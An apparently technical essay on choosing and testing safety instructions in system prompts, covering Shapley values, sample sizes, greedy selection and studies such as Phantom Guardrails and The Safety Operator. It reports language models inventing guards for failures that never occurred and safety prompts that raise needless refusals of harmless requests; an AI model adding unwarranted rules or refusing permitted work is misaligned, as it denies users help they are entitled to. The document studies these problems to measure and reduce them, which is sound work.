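Probabilities still carry some information about behaviour. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the probability of the opening "I can't" on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ranked a refused request above an answered one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a difference, as Tang and colleagues do, probably helps. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares scores for words that signal compliance with scores for words that signal refusal. The two scores rise and fall together for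 reasons unrelated to safety, and subtracting one from the other removes most of this shared variation. The difference predicted outcomes better than the refusal score alone, though the paper measured it on replies the model was generating, not on fixed reference texts.

The margin is therefore best suited to screening. Computing it takes two scoring passes per prompt, while finding a rare failure may take hundreds of generated replies. However, it requires the probabilities of a supplied reply, which a deployer can get from an open-weight model but often not from a rented one. Before changing a live prompt, the deployer should have the model generate replies and apply the same two tests to the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate.

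### Instructions that duplicate each other

Leave-one-out can fail badly even with perfect measurements. Suppose a model fulfils 23% of harmful requests without safety instructions. Rules A and B do the same job in different words. Either one alone lowers the rate by 8 points, and using both lowers it no further. Rule C does something else and always lowers the rate by 3 points.

| Safety instructions in the prompt | Attack success rate |
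|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| C only | 20% |
| A, B, or both | 15% |
| C with A, B, or both | 12% |

Removing A from the full prompt leaves the attack success rate at 12%, because B compensates for its absence, so A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. A deployer who deleted every instruction with a score of zero would lose both, and the rate would rise to 20%. Add-one-in has the opposite fault, because it counts the shared effect of A and B twice. It gives A and B 8 points each and C 3 points, a total of 19, although the three rules together lower the rate by only 11 points.

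The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's joint earnings among its members, takes account of both situations. To calculate it, imagine adding the instructions one at a time in every possible order. Record how much each instruction lowers the rate when it arrives, and average over the orders. A arrives before B in half of them and contributes 8 points. In the other half it arrives after B and contributes nothing, so its average is 4. The general formula is:

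φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that lacks instruction i. |S| is the number of instructions in S, and n is the number in the pool. The function v gives the benefit of a set, here the reduction in attack success rate compared with no instructions. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which the instructions in S, and no others, come before i.

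| Rule | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 3 | 11 |

Shapley values add up to the benefit of the full set. Instructions that contribute equally to every set receive equal scores, and an instruction that never changes anything receives zero. These properties explain much of the method's appeal for dividing credit.

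*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a parallel example with AI agents instead of instructions. Three agents produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero points, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3.

But a deployer can't tell from a Shapley value which instructions are safe to remove. A scores 4, yet removing it from the full prompt has no effect. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same point for two identical models, which each receive half the credit even though either could replace the other. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) shows that duplicates split their joint value equally, so the problem grows with the number of copies. If the pool contained ten versions of rule A, each would score 0.8, well below C. A deployer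 who deleted the lowest-scoring instructions would remove all ten and lose the most valuable protection in the prompt.

Comparing add-one-in with leave-one-out is a better way to find duplicates. An instruction that scores 8 by add-one-in and zero by leave-one-out probably overlaps with another. The reverse pattern suggests that instructions depend on each other. If two instructions have no effect separately but lower the rate by 6 points together, each scores zero by add-one-in, 6 by leave-one-out and 3 by the Shapley value. Anyone using these scores to choose a set of instructions should measure again after each change.

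Alternative wordings of a rule need different treatment, because a sensible prompt would never contain all of them. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) adapts the Shapley value to components that cannot appear together. The adapted version averages each component's effect only over the prompts in which that component could appear.

### A comparison on real instructions

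Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, compared the three scores on "skills", which are instruction files that an AI agent reads before a multi-step task. The three skills were for filling in offer letters, repairing a factory schedule and turning dialogue into a graph. The researchers split each skill into 9 to 11 blocks and ran the agent with every possible subset of blocks, which made 512 to 2,048 versions per skill. They scored each version by the share of three test tasks that the agent completed.

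Scoring blocks by leave-one-out or in isolation produced many ties, while Shapley values separated the blocks. The coarse scoring probably partly explains this. With three tasks, any single comparison gives a difference of zero, one third, two thirds or one, in either direction, so many blocks are bound to tie. For a skill with ten blocks, each Shapley value combines 512 such comparisons and can take many more values, which makes the ranking finer but not necessarily more accurate.

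Liu and colleagues also deleted blocks in order of rank, reasoning that performance should fall fastest under the best ranking. It fell fastest under the Shapley ranking for all three skills. However, they measured performance as the average over all subsets without the deleted blocks, which reuses the runs from which they had calculated the Shapley values. This put leave-one-out at a disadvantage, because that method measures the effect of a deletion from the full prompt instead. Testing the rankings on new tasks would have been fairer.

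The results also concern task success rather than safety, and the researchers do not name the model or report how large the falls were. The results do show that the calculation is possible with ordinary written instructions. The case for preferring Shapley values when ranking safety instructions is mainly mathematical.

The blocks' scores suggest the hypothesis that safety rules may help more when they connect a condition to an action. High-scoring blocks tended to do this. One contained code for deciding when to move a job to a different machine, and it raised the success rate by an average of about 12 points. Blocks of background information tended to score near zero, including a remark about the internal structure of Word files.

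Running every subset soon becomes impractical, so Liu and colleagues also tested an approximation. Each version of a ten-block skill differs by a single block from ten others, so one run can be used in several comparisons. Their method chooses the versions that add the most useful comparisons. It runs three times the square of the number of blocks, or 432 versions for twelve instructions instead of 4,096. Its estimates were closer to the exact values than those of four other approximations using the same number of versions, although the researchers acknowledge that the method's estimates are biased.

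### How many requests a comparison needs

All these scores depend on differences between measured rates, and small differences are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a deployer tests rule C by leave-one-out, using 100 harmful requests for each prompt, and finds an attack success rate of 15% without the rule and 12% with it. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference, is:

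√(0.15 × 0.85/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.048

The observed difference of 3 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 4.8 points, so a useless rule could easily have produced the same result.

Researchers usually want a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of requests:

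N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Here δ is the true difference the deployer hopes to detect, and σ² is the variance of the difference on a single request. With separate random samples for the two prompts, σ² is 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.233. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 2,000 requests per prompt, and detecting half that difference takes roughly four times as many.

Testing the same requests under both prompts can reduce this number. The model will refuse many requests under both prompts and fulfil some under both. These requests affect both rates equally, so the difference depends only on requests whose outcome changes. Suppose the model fulfils 4% of requests only when C is absent and 1% only when C is present. The difference is still 3 points, but σ² falls to about 0.049 and the deployer needs only about 430 requests. If the two shares are 9% and 6%, the deployer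 needs about 1,300. A small pilot test can indicate which case is closer to the deployer's own.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra replies. Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. One model's answers under two nearly identical prompts may agree more often than the answers of two different models, which would make the reduction larger.

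Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation in scores, the choice of questions and differences between a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the second. For a coding test with 164 questions and models that solve about half of them, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant with unpaired scores, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points with both pairing and averaging. But ten replies to each of 100 harmful requests still cover only 100 requests, and the results may not hold for others.

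Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable token each time, doesn't remove all the noise. Jiang and colleagues had a language model judge medical answers from different combinations of agents three times at this setting. For the answer from all the agents together, the verdicts split two to one on about 5% of the criteria. For 22% of the criteria, they split on the answer from at least one combination. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that random variation can also break the properties that make Shapley values attractive. For example, two identical rules may receive different scores because the model answered differently in different runs.

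Leave-one-out testing of a pool of twelve rules needs 13 prompts, or about 5,600 replies at 430 requests per prompt. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one rule will appear to have an effect even if none does. Dividing the 5% by twelve keeps the overall risk below 5%, but raises the number of requests per prompt from 430 to roughly 750.

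## Choosing a set of instructions

Scores for single instructions don't settle which ones belong in the prompt, because instructions can duplicate, support or undermine each other. The deployer has to compare whole sets. In symbols, the problem is:

maximise R(S) over all sets S from the candidate pool with |S| ≤ k

R(S) is the model's score on the test requests when the prompt contains exactly the instructions in S. The limit k is the largest number of instructions the deployer will accept.

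R deserves as much thought as the search itself. If it rewards only a lower attack success rate, an instruction to refuse every request will beat everything else in the pool. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for needless refusals:

R(S) = fall in attack success rate − λ × rise in over-refusal rate

λ is the number of points of attack success rate that one point of over-refusal is worth. An instruction that lowers attack success by 6 points and raises over-refusal by 12 scores 3 if λ is 0.25, and −6 if λ is 1. The other remedy is to set a limit on over-refusal in advance and reject any set that exceeds it, however much harm the set prevents.

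### Trying every set

With a small pool of instructions, the deployer can score every allowed set and choose the best. A pool of twelve has 794 sets of at most four instructions, including the empty set. Testing each set on 430 requests, the number the earlier example needed to detect a 3-point difference, would require about 341,000 replies.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) score every possible set of fragments to find the best prompt when their pool has 15 fragments or fewer, which is up to 32,767 sets. They point out that the winner is certain to be the best only on the fixed test items. When scores are noisy, another set could easily do better on new items.

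### Adding one instruction at a time

Forward greedy selection needs far fewer measurements:

1. Score the prompt without any safety instructions.
2. Add each candidate to it in turn, and score each resulting prompt.
3. Keep the candidate that raised R the most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining candidates, until the set has k instructions or no candidate raises the score.

Choosing four instructions from twelve, one at a time, requires testing 12 + 11 + 10 + 9 = 42 prompts plus the baseline. At 430 replies per prompt, that is about 18,500 replies.

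Greedy selection does better than ranking in the earlier example with three rules. The duplicates, A and B, have Shapley values of 4 each and C has 3, so a deployer who takes the two highest values gets A and B, which together lower the attack success rate by 8 points. Greedy selection also starts with A (or B, since they tie), but then measures the other rules again with A in the prompt. B now adds nothing and C adds 3 points, so the deployer ends up with A and C, which together lower the rate by 11 points.

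Greedy selection can still miss the best set. Suppose a broad rule stops 6 harmful replies per 100 requests, and two narrow rules stop 5 each, with no overlap between them. The broad rule also stops 3 of the 5 replies that each narrow rule stops. Greedy selection picks the broad rule first because it stops the most, and either narrow rule then adds only 2, for a total of 8. The two narrow rules together would have stopped 10.

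A deletion pass can repair this kind of mistake. If the deployer temporarily allows a third rule, greedy selection adds the other narrow one and the total reaches 10. The deployer can then delete the broad rule without lowering the total, because the two narrow rules cover everything it did. This leaves the best pair.

### When greedy selection has a guarantee

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the score of the best set of the same size, provided the score is zero for the empty set, monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding an instruction never lowers the score. Submodular means that an instruction never adds more to the score of a larger set than to that of a smaller set contained in it.

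To prove the guarantee, let V be the value of the best set of k instructions, and v the value of the greedy set so far. Adding every member of the best set to the greedy set would bring its value to at least V, because additions never hurt. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding those members separately must total at least V − v, so at least one member is worth (V − v)/k or more. The greedy step takes the candidate with the largest gain, so it closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times V, which is less than V/e for any k. The guarantee is better for small sets, at 75% of V for two instructions and 68% for four.

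Safety instructions can break both conditions. If a score penalises over-refusal, adding an instruction lowers it when the needless refusals outweigh the added protection. An instruction can also lower the score by conflicting with another. Diminishing returns fail when instructions depend on each other. If two rules work only together, neither improves the score on its own, so greedy selection has no basis for picking either. A deployer who suspects that two instructions depend on each other, such as a definition and the rule that uses it, can put them in the pool as a single candidate.

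The theorem also assumes exact scores. With measured scores, the candidate that appears to add the most may simply have had a lucky run.

### Greedy selection on real prompts

Spangher and colleagues used a variant of this method on six benchmarks, including question answering and fact checking. Their candidates were short fragments of instruction, such as a ban on filler words. A language model suggested most of them, and the rest came from the edits of an automatic prompt optimiser. The pools held 68 to 164 fragments, too many to test every combination. Even ordinary greedy selection would require testing almost 1,600 prompts to choose ten fragments from 164.

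Spangher and colleagues therefore rank the candidates only once. They add each fragment alone to a starting prompt, score the resulting prompt on 100 items and discard any fragment that doesn't help. They then go down the ranking and keep a fragment only if adding it improves the whole prompt. Next, they try deleting each fragment they have kept, and remove it if the score doesn't fall. They also retry the skipped fragments, in case some now help. Finally, they compare the new prompt with the starting prompt on held-out items and keep it only if it does better.

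With the same number of model calls, this approach beat existing prompt optimisers by up to 14% on four benchmarks and did not differ significantly from them on the other two. In separate controls on models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, shuffled or irrelevant text did not produce the gains, which indicated that they came from the fragments' content. Length and benefit were uncorrelated across 360 fragments, so a deployer has no reason to favour longer ones.

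The researchers acknowledge that their score is neither monotone nor submodular, and they estimated how far it is from submodular. The submodularity ratio γ is the worst-case ratio of the total gain from adding instructions separately to the gain from adding them together. It is 1 when instructions neither duplicate nor depend on each other. For a monotone score, the greedy guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is 63% at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 0.5. The researchers found a value near 1 but warn that it comes from a sample of pairs and may be too high. The guarantee also requires a monotone score, and theirs is not monotone at any γ because adding an instruction can lower it.

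Discarding every fragment that fails on its own could lose some that work only in combination. A test of 120 random pairs of rejected fragments, all from one fact-checking pool, found no pair with a gain that held up when measured again. That is reassuring for ordinary task instructions. Safety rules may interact more, because a rule that forbids something and a rule that makes an exception to it are useful mainly as a pair. The experiment did not measure refusals.

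### Limits on side effects

A set of instructions that raises the average score can still damage something the deployer cares about. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *MedConstBench* with a do-no-harm rule. They tested ten open-weight models, most with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 medical ethics questions. Each model answered with each of four system prompts: a plain one, one based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles (AMA), one based on World Health Organization guidance for AI in health (WHO), and a short safety prompt built around "first, do no harm".

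The other nine models graded every answer from 0 to 2 on autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The do-no-harm rule allows a prompt c for a model m only if no principle P falls by more than 0.1 compared with the plain prompt c₀:

Score_P(m, c) − Score_P(m, c₀) ≥ −0.1 for every P

Among the prompts that pass, the deployer chooses the one with the highest score on whichever principle has priority, or on the overall average. The plain prompt always passes, so the deployer always has at least one prompt to use. The table shows overall scores on the clinical dilemmas.

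| System prompt | Mean of ten models | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| AMA | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| WHO | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| Short safety prompt | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| Chosen for each model | 1.77 | 1.67 |

The WHO prompt was the best choice for eight of the ten models. Compared with the plain prompt, which had no ethical guidance, it raised MiMo-7B's score from 1.52 to 1.71 but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 1.57 to 1.25, with losses on all four principles. Choosing the WHO prompt for its average score would therefore have been a mistake for a deployer using Llama-3-8B. The short safety prompt scored slightly lower on average than the plain prompt. With OLMo-2-32B, for example, it lowered the justice score from 1.46 to 1.26 and the autonomy score from 1.70 to 1.55.

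These results are good evidence for choosing instructions separately for each model, but weak evidence for the do-no-harm rule. Yang and colleagues report that the prompts they chose had the same average and worst scores as those picked by an oracle that always picks the best prompt. They appear to have chosen and scored the prompts on the same questions, so a close match was nearly inevitable. The match also means that the 0.1 limit never ruled out a top-scoring prompt, so choosing the prompt with the highest overall score would have done equally well here.

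The rule is still sensible for safety instructions, where trade-offs are common. A deployer could require that over-refusal and task accuracy each worsen by no more than some tolerance, and then choose the set with the lowest attack success rate. The tolerance has to allow for chance, because a set with a measured loss of 0.09 passes a limit of 0.1 even if its true loss is 0.15. A stricter version accepts a set only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies within the tolerance.

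### Searching prompts and filters together

Many products also have a content filter, a separate classifier that replaces replies that seem harmful with a stock refusal. The best instructions may depend on the filter, since a rule is redundant if the filter already catches the replies it would prevent. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched over instructions and filter settings together, using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an old and small open-weight model. The search covered 48 combinations of four safety snippets (two against jailbreaks and two against malware) and three filter settings.

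Abdulkadir first tested all 48 combinations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. He then used Optuna, a program for tuning software settings, to search for good combinations without those results. Optuna chooses each new trial based on the scores of earlier ones. It minimised a weighted sum, with 40% on each of the two attack success rates and 10% each on harmless requests and response time. After 24 trials with ten requests of each kind, he tested the five best combinations on the full sets and found them about as good as the best of the 48.

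Optuna's trials took 720 replies, or 1,470 with the final tests, compared with 7,200 for the full search. But a good combination was easy to find among only 48. A random selection of 24 would include at least one of the best five more than 97% of the time. Black-box search is more useful when there are thousands of combinations, and this experiment doesn't test that.

The results for individual combinations raise a bigger problem. Percentages for harmless requests are the share of replies that the classifier labelled harmful.

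| Safety snippets | Filter | Malware attack success | Jailbreak attack success | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| All four | None | 50% | 96% | 32% |
| None | Threshold 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| All four | Threshold 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 22% |

Without the filter, adding all four snippets made almost no difference to either attack success rate. With 50 requests, chance alone moves a rate near 50% by about seven points. Most of the differences in malware results are therefore too small to distinguish from chance, and a search based on them will mostly select instructions that scored well by luck.

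The jailbreak scores may not measure what they are meant to, because the same classifier both filters the replies and judges them, as Abdulkadir acknowledges. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter substitutes a stock refusal for every reply that the classifier rates as more likely harmful than not. If the judge uses the same threshold, only those stock refusals can still count as successful attacks. That could happen because the classifier also reads the request, and a jailbreak looks harmful whatever the reply. The score also has no real penalty for over-refusal, since a polite refusal of a harmless request would normally count as safe. These faults matter more in an automatic search than in a single test, because the search finds whatever the score rewards.

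### Selection bias

Selection bias arises because the best candidate's score is usually partly due to luck. The table shows, in standard errors, how good the best of several useless candidates will look on average if their chance errors are independent.

| Useless candidates | Expected result of the best one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

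In the earlier example with 430 paired requests, the standard error was about 1.1 percentage points. The best of 20 useless rules would therefore seem to lower the attack success rate by about 2 points, which is two thirds of the 3-point effect the test was meant to detect. The exact figure varies because candidates that share a baseline measurement also share its errors, but the bias remains.

Greedy selection makes the problem worse because it scores so many prompts. Choosing four instructions from 20 involves 74 comparisons, and the best of 74 prompts with no real effect appears to help by about 2.4 standard errors. Spangher and colleagues measured each of up to 164 fragments once and ranked them without correcting for the number of comparisons. They rely on the later passes and the held-out check to remove fragments that ranked well by chance.

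The winning prompt may still be the best candidate available, but the deployer needs a held-out set of test requests to measure how much it helps. The deployer should set these requests aside before the search and use them only to compare the chosen prompt with the original. The test set shouldn't include rewordings of requests from the search, because those wouldn't really be new.

This final test compares only two prompts, so it needs no correction for the dozens of comparisons made during the search. With the figures from the earlier example, 430 held-out requests are enough to detect a 3-point improvement. The result applies to the set as a whole and doesn't show that every instruction in it helps.

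The held-out requests also become less useful when reused. If a prompt fails the test and the deployer adjusts it and tries again on the same requests, the deployer is now using those requests to choose the prompt. After twenty attempts, the best result has the same bias as before. Each new round of selection needs some fresh requests.

### Specific and general instructions

A search can find good instructions only if they are among the candidates. One experiment suggests that instructions about the particular task are much better candidates than general statements of good conduct. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a language model helps engineers find hazards in systems such as automatic brakes. They wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad safety analysis, for instance by tempting the model to cite an invented standard or skip a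 required step. They ran each request three times with each of five prompts and graded the answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe).

| Instructions in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Mean score 1.03 |
| General list of principles | Mean score 1.05 |
| 21 specific principles | Mean score 1.85 |
| General list and 21 specific principles | 3.6% above the specific principles alone (not significant) |
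| The same, plus 8 principles on record-keeping and oversight | 4.3% below the previous row (not significant) |

The general list, a constitution of 58 principles that Anthropic published in 2023, had no measurable effect. The specific principles raised the score by 79% (p = 0.0004), and the share of fully safe results rose from 10% to 80%. Each specific principle describes something the model can do at a definite point in the task. One requires a testable condition in every safety constraint, such as a warning within 200 milliseconds, and another requires a marker beside every cited standard so that someone will verify it.

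The size of the gain partly reflects how closely the principles matched the test. The researchers didn't use the 20 requests to write the principles, but the principles prohibit the same faults that the requests provoke, such as invented standards and excessive confidence. The same team also wrote the grading rules. The result is still useful, because a deployer with a list of known failures is in much the same position, but the test measured the quality of engineering analysis, not refusals of harmful requests. With only 20 requests, it could also have missed a small benefit from the general list.

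Tetteh and colleagues added the principles in blocks and tested five prompts. When the pool is large, starting with blocks reduces the number of tests, because the principles in a block with no effect may not be worth testing separately. But block testing can't identify which of the 21 specific principles produced the gain. A handful might account for all of it, and removing principles from the block and retesting would show whether they do.

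### Choosing principles for training

A method from research on training could narrow a pool of candidate instructions before any are tested for their effect on behaviour. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) selected principles for constitutional AI, in which written principles determine which of two replies a model learns to prefer. They had Llama-3-8B choose between two replies in 300 conversations, once for each of 58 principles from Anthropic. Principles that led to the same choices were probably redundant. They graphed how strongly the choices under different principles correlated, and kept 15 principles that were distinct, well connected to the rest and stable when they repeated the analysis on resampled data.

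They then trained one version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on all 58 principles and another on the 15.

| Test | Untrained on principles | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resistance to misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |

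The model trained with the smaller set did better on two of the three tests, and scores for general knowledge and mathematics were almost the same. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the selection method, because the comparison didn't include a model trained with 15 principles picked at random. The results also don't show that a shorter system prompt works better, because the principles were used to label training examples and weren't in the finished model's prompt.

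Instructions that work in training may do little in a prompt, and vice versa. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that training on a 58-principle constitution from Anthropic clearly improved the Llama model's safety scores. Tetteh and colleagues measured no benefit from putting a constitution in the prompt, though they tested a very different task. The best wording may also depend on how the principles are used. When a model used them to choose between replies, positively worded principles ("choose the reply that is most reliable") had 27% higher odds of matching human preferences than negatively worded ones. After training, however, the models followed many of the negatively worded principles better.

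The correlation method could still help a deployer with hundreds of candidate rules. In the three-rule example, it would probably flag A and B as duplicates before anyone ran a harmful request. But it measures only similarity, so the rules that remain may all be useless, and the deployer still has to test them.

### Rules for failures that never happened

Deployers often add a rule after something goes wrong, and some now ask a language model to read the logs and propose one. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models propose rules that the logs don't justify. They gave five models a menu of four software guards and the records of a simple board game, with every move marked as legal. One guard blocked violations of an unspecified "special rule", which the game did not have.

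When the records had no notable pattern, the models switched on the special-rule guard in none of 60 runs. When some games happened to repeat a square, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and cited legal moves as violations. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15, and two of the five models never switched it on. The models probably made this mistake because repetition matters in real board games. Three other patterns, which match no familiar rule, produced no false alarms in 180 runs.

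Either of two small changes to the instructions brought the count to zero: telling the model that the list of rules was complete, or removing the suggestion that the games contained failures. Asking a model to "write a rule for every problem in these logs" therefore encourages it to invent problems. A neutral request for whatever rules the logs justify is safer.

Wang and colleagues then let the models add guards over four rounds, with no way to remove one, and compared three conditions for accepting an addition:

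- If the score only had to stay the same, 11 of 60 runs had the unnecessary guard by the end.
- If the score had to rise, two runs had it, because the model proposed it together with guards that did help.
- If the model had to cite a recorded failure that the guard would prevent, and a program confirmed it, no run had it. All 60 still adopted the two guards they needed.

These guards were code in a toy game, and the unnecessary one did nothing. An unnecessary sentence in a system prompt may be worse, since it can cause refusals. The third condition carries over easily to system prompts. Each proposed safety instruction should come with at least one request that the model gets wrong without the instruction and right with it, preferably over several runs. The deployer should also test proposals one by one, so that a useless rule isn't accepted because it was tested with a useful one. A regular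 deletion pass removes rules that no longer do anything, provided that the default is to delete a rule when removing it does no harm.

Very rare and very serious harms are a reasonable exception. A few hundred ordinary test requests may contain no example of such a harm, so a valuable rule against it would score zero and the search would drop it. The deployer can fix this by writing test requests for that harm. If the model already handles all of them correctly without the rule, the case for including the rule is weak. If nobody can write a good test, the deployer can keep the rule as a precaution, but should still measure how many harmless requests it blocks.

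### Testing again when the model changes

A deployer who switches to another model has to retest the chosen set. Tetteh and colleagues point out that hosted models can also change without notice. Their tool therefore records the model's identifier, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the instructions for every run, so that a deployer can trace a later change in the scores to a change in one of them.

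Retesting on a new model can take far fewer replies than the original search. For a set of four instructions from a pool of twelve, the deployer scores the new model with no safety instructions, with the current set, with the set minus each of its members, and with the set plus each of the eight rejected candidates. That makes 14 prompts, or about 6,000 replies at 430 per prompt. If removing an instruction doesn't worsen the score, the new model may already do what it asks without it. If adding a rejected candidate now improves the score, the deployer can resume greedy selection from the current set. The deployer should confirm any change on held-out requests.

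Yang and colleagues suggest that even fewer tests may be enough. They compared choices based on a small sample of dilemmas with choices based on all 400. With 30 dilemmas, the choices matched 89% of the time, and the worst loss in overall score was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 2. With ten, they matched 81% of the time, and the worst loss was 0.099. But Yang and colleagues were choosing among only four very different prompts, using graded scores averaged over nine judges. Thirty requests are too few to distinguish an attack success rate of 12% from one of 15%, since about four or five attacks would succeed in either case.

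They also applied their selection rule to three models they had not used before, and for each model it picked the top-scoring prompt on both sets of questions. The WHO prompt scored highest or tied for highest in all six cases, so always choosing it would have worked equally well. Llama-3-8B is still the better example of the risk. Its loss of 0.32 is large enough that a test of a few dozen questions could catch it before the product goes live.

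## Rewriting and shortening a safety prompt

After choosing the instructions, a deployer can still reword them. Better wording might stop more harmful answers or cause fewer needless refusals, and shorter wording saves money on every request. But any rewrite can weaken a rule that used to work, so the new prompt needs its own tests.

### Learning a prompt from refusals

Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless questions. They also devised Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), a method that tries to increase refusals of harmful questions and reduce refusals of harmless ones. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. Written text can only produce the embeddings of real tokens, but an optimiser can adjust the numbers freely. The result is a "soft" prompt, which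 affects the model but has no wording.

1. Run harmful and harmless questions through the model, with and without several written safety prompts. Record the hidden state at the end of each input and reduce it to four dimensions.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the probability of refusal from those four numbers. The direction in which the prediction rises is the refusal direction.
3. Start from the embeddings of a written safety prompt. Adjust them so that harmful questions move along the refusal direction and harmless ones move against it, with a penalty for changing the hidden states in other ways.

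The model's own weights stay fixed. Starting from Llama 2's official safety prompt, DRO lowered average compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench from 10.3% to 1.4% across eight models. Refusals of held-out harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. Without the refusal-direction term, compliance with harmful requests was 10.0%, so nearly all of the reduction came from that term. Without the penalty, the average win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

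### The Safety Operator

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly an instruction changes the model's computation, then try to increase that effect on harmful requests and remove it on harmless ones. Their method doesn't use a refusal direction.

Each layer of a language model has an attention step followed by a feedforward step, which processes each token's numbers separately. Dherin and colleagues look at the list of numbers, or vector, that enters the feedforward step at the last token before the model starts its reply. They compute it once without the safety instruction (A_clean) and once with it (A_safe). The instruction's effect is the difference:

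δ = A_safe − A_clean

They then write this effect as a matrix, the Safety Operator:

S = I + δ A_cleanᵀ / ‖A_clean‖²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Multiplying A_clean by S gives exactly A_safe, so a model without the instruction would compute the same thing at this point if S were built into its weights. The second part of S has rank one, which means that it can only push vectors in a single direction, δ. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors that lie in a particular direction. All the eigenvalues of S are 1 except possibly the one for δ:

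λ = (A_safe · A_clean) / ‖A_clean‖² = (‖A_safe‖ / ‖A_clean‖) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. As a toy example, let A_clean be (2, 0) and A_safe be (3, 1). Then δ is (1, 1) and λ is 6/4 = 1.5, so S stretches vectors in the direction of δ by 50%.

The search for a better prompt minimises this loss, averaged over a range of layers:

Loss = −(mean of λ² on harmful requests) + ρ × (mean of (1 − λ²)² on harmless requests)

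The first term rewards a large λ on harmful requests. The second penalises any λ other than 1 on harmless requests, where the instruction ideally does nothing. The weight ρ balances the two terms, and a higher ρ should mean fewer needless refusals but weaker protection.

However, λ can be 1 even when the instruction has an effect. If A_safe in the toy example were (2, 1), λ would be 1 although the vector had changed. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on the observation that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9. But a cosine of 0.9 is not very close, since with a λ of 1 it makes δ almost half as long as A_clean.

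The loss also does not measure refusal. A large λ means the instruction has a strong effect, but that effect could be a change of tone. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether λ controls refusals.

### A short and a long instruction on Gemma 3

The main experiments used Gemma 3 1B, a very small open-weight model from Google. Dherin and colleagues took the 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in JailbreakBench and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 more. They divided the 300 pairs equally among training, choosing candidates and final testing.

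A frontier model wrote two safety instructions, both based on a 2021 paper about helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The short one is a single 32-word sentence that ends by telling the model to "strictly refuse any requests that solicit dangerous, toxic, or unethical content". The long one has 275 words, with ten directives and a closing rule that harmlessness and honesty always take priority over helpfulness. The table gives the results on the test requests before any optimisation, with d′ and c calculated from the two rates.

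| Safety instruction | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.53% | 11.59% | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| 32 words | 13.81% | 19.59% | 1.9 | −0.12 |
| 275 words | 4.60% | 44.56% | 1.8 | −0.77 |

Removing the short instruction nearly doubles the attack success rate and cuts over-refusal by 8 points. The long instruction prevents most of the remaining harmful answers but makes the model refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Discriminability hardly changes from row to row while the criterion falls steadily, which is consistent with a general increase in refusals.

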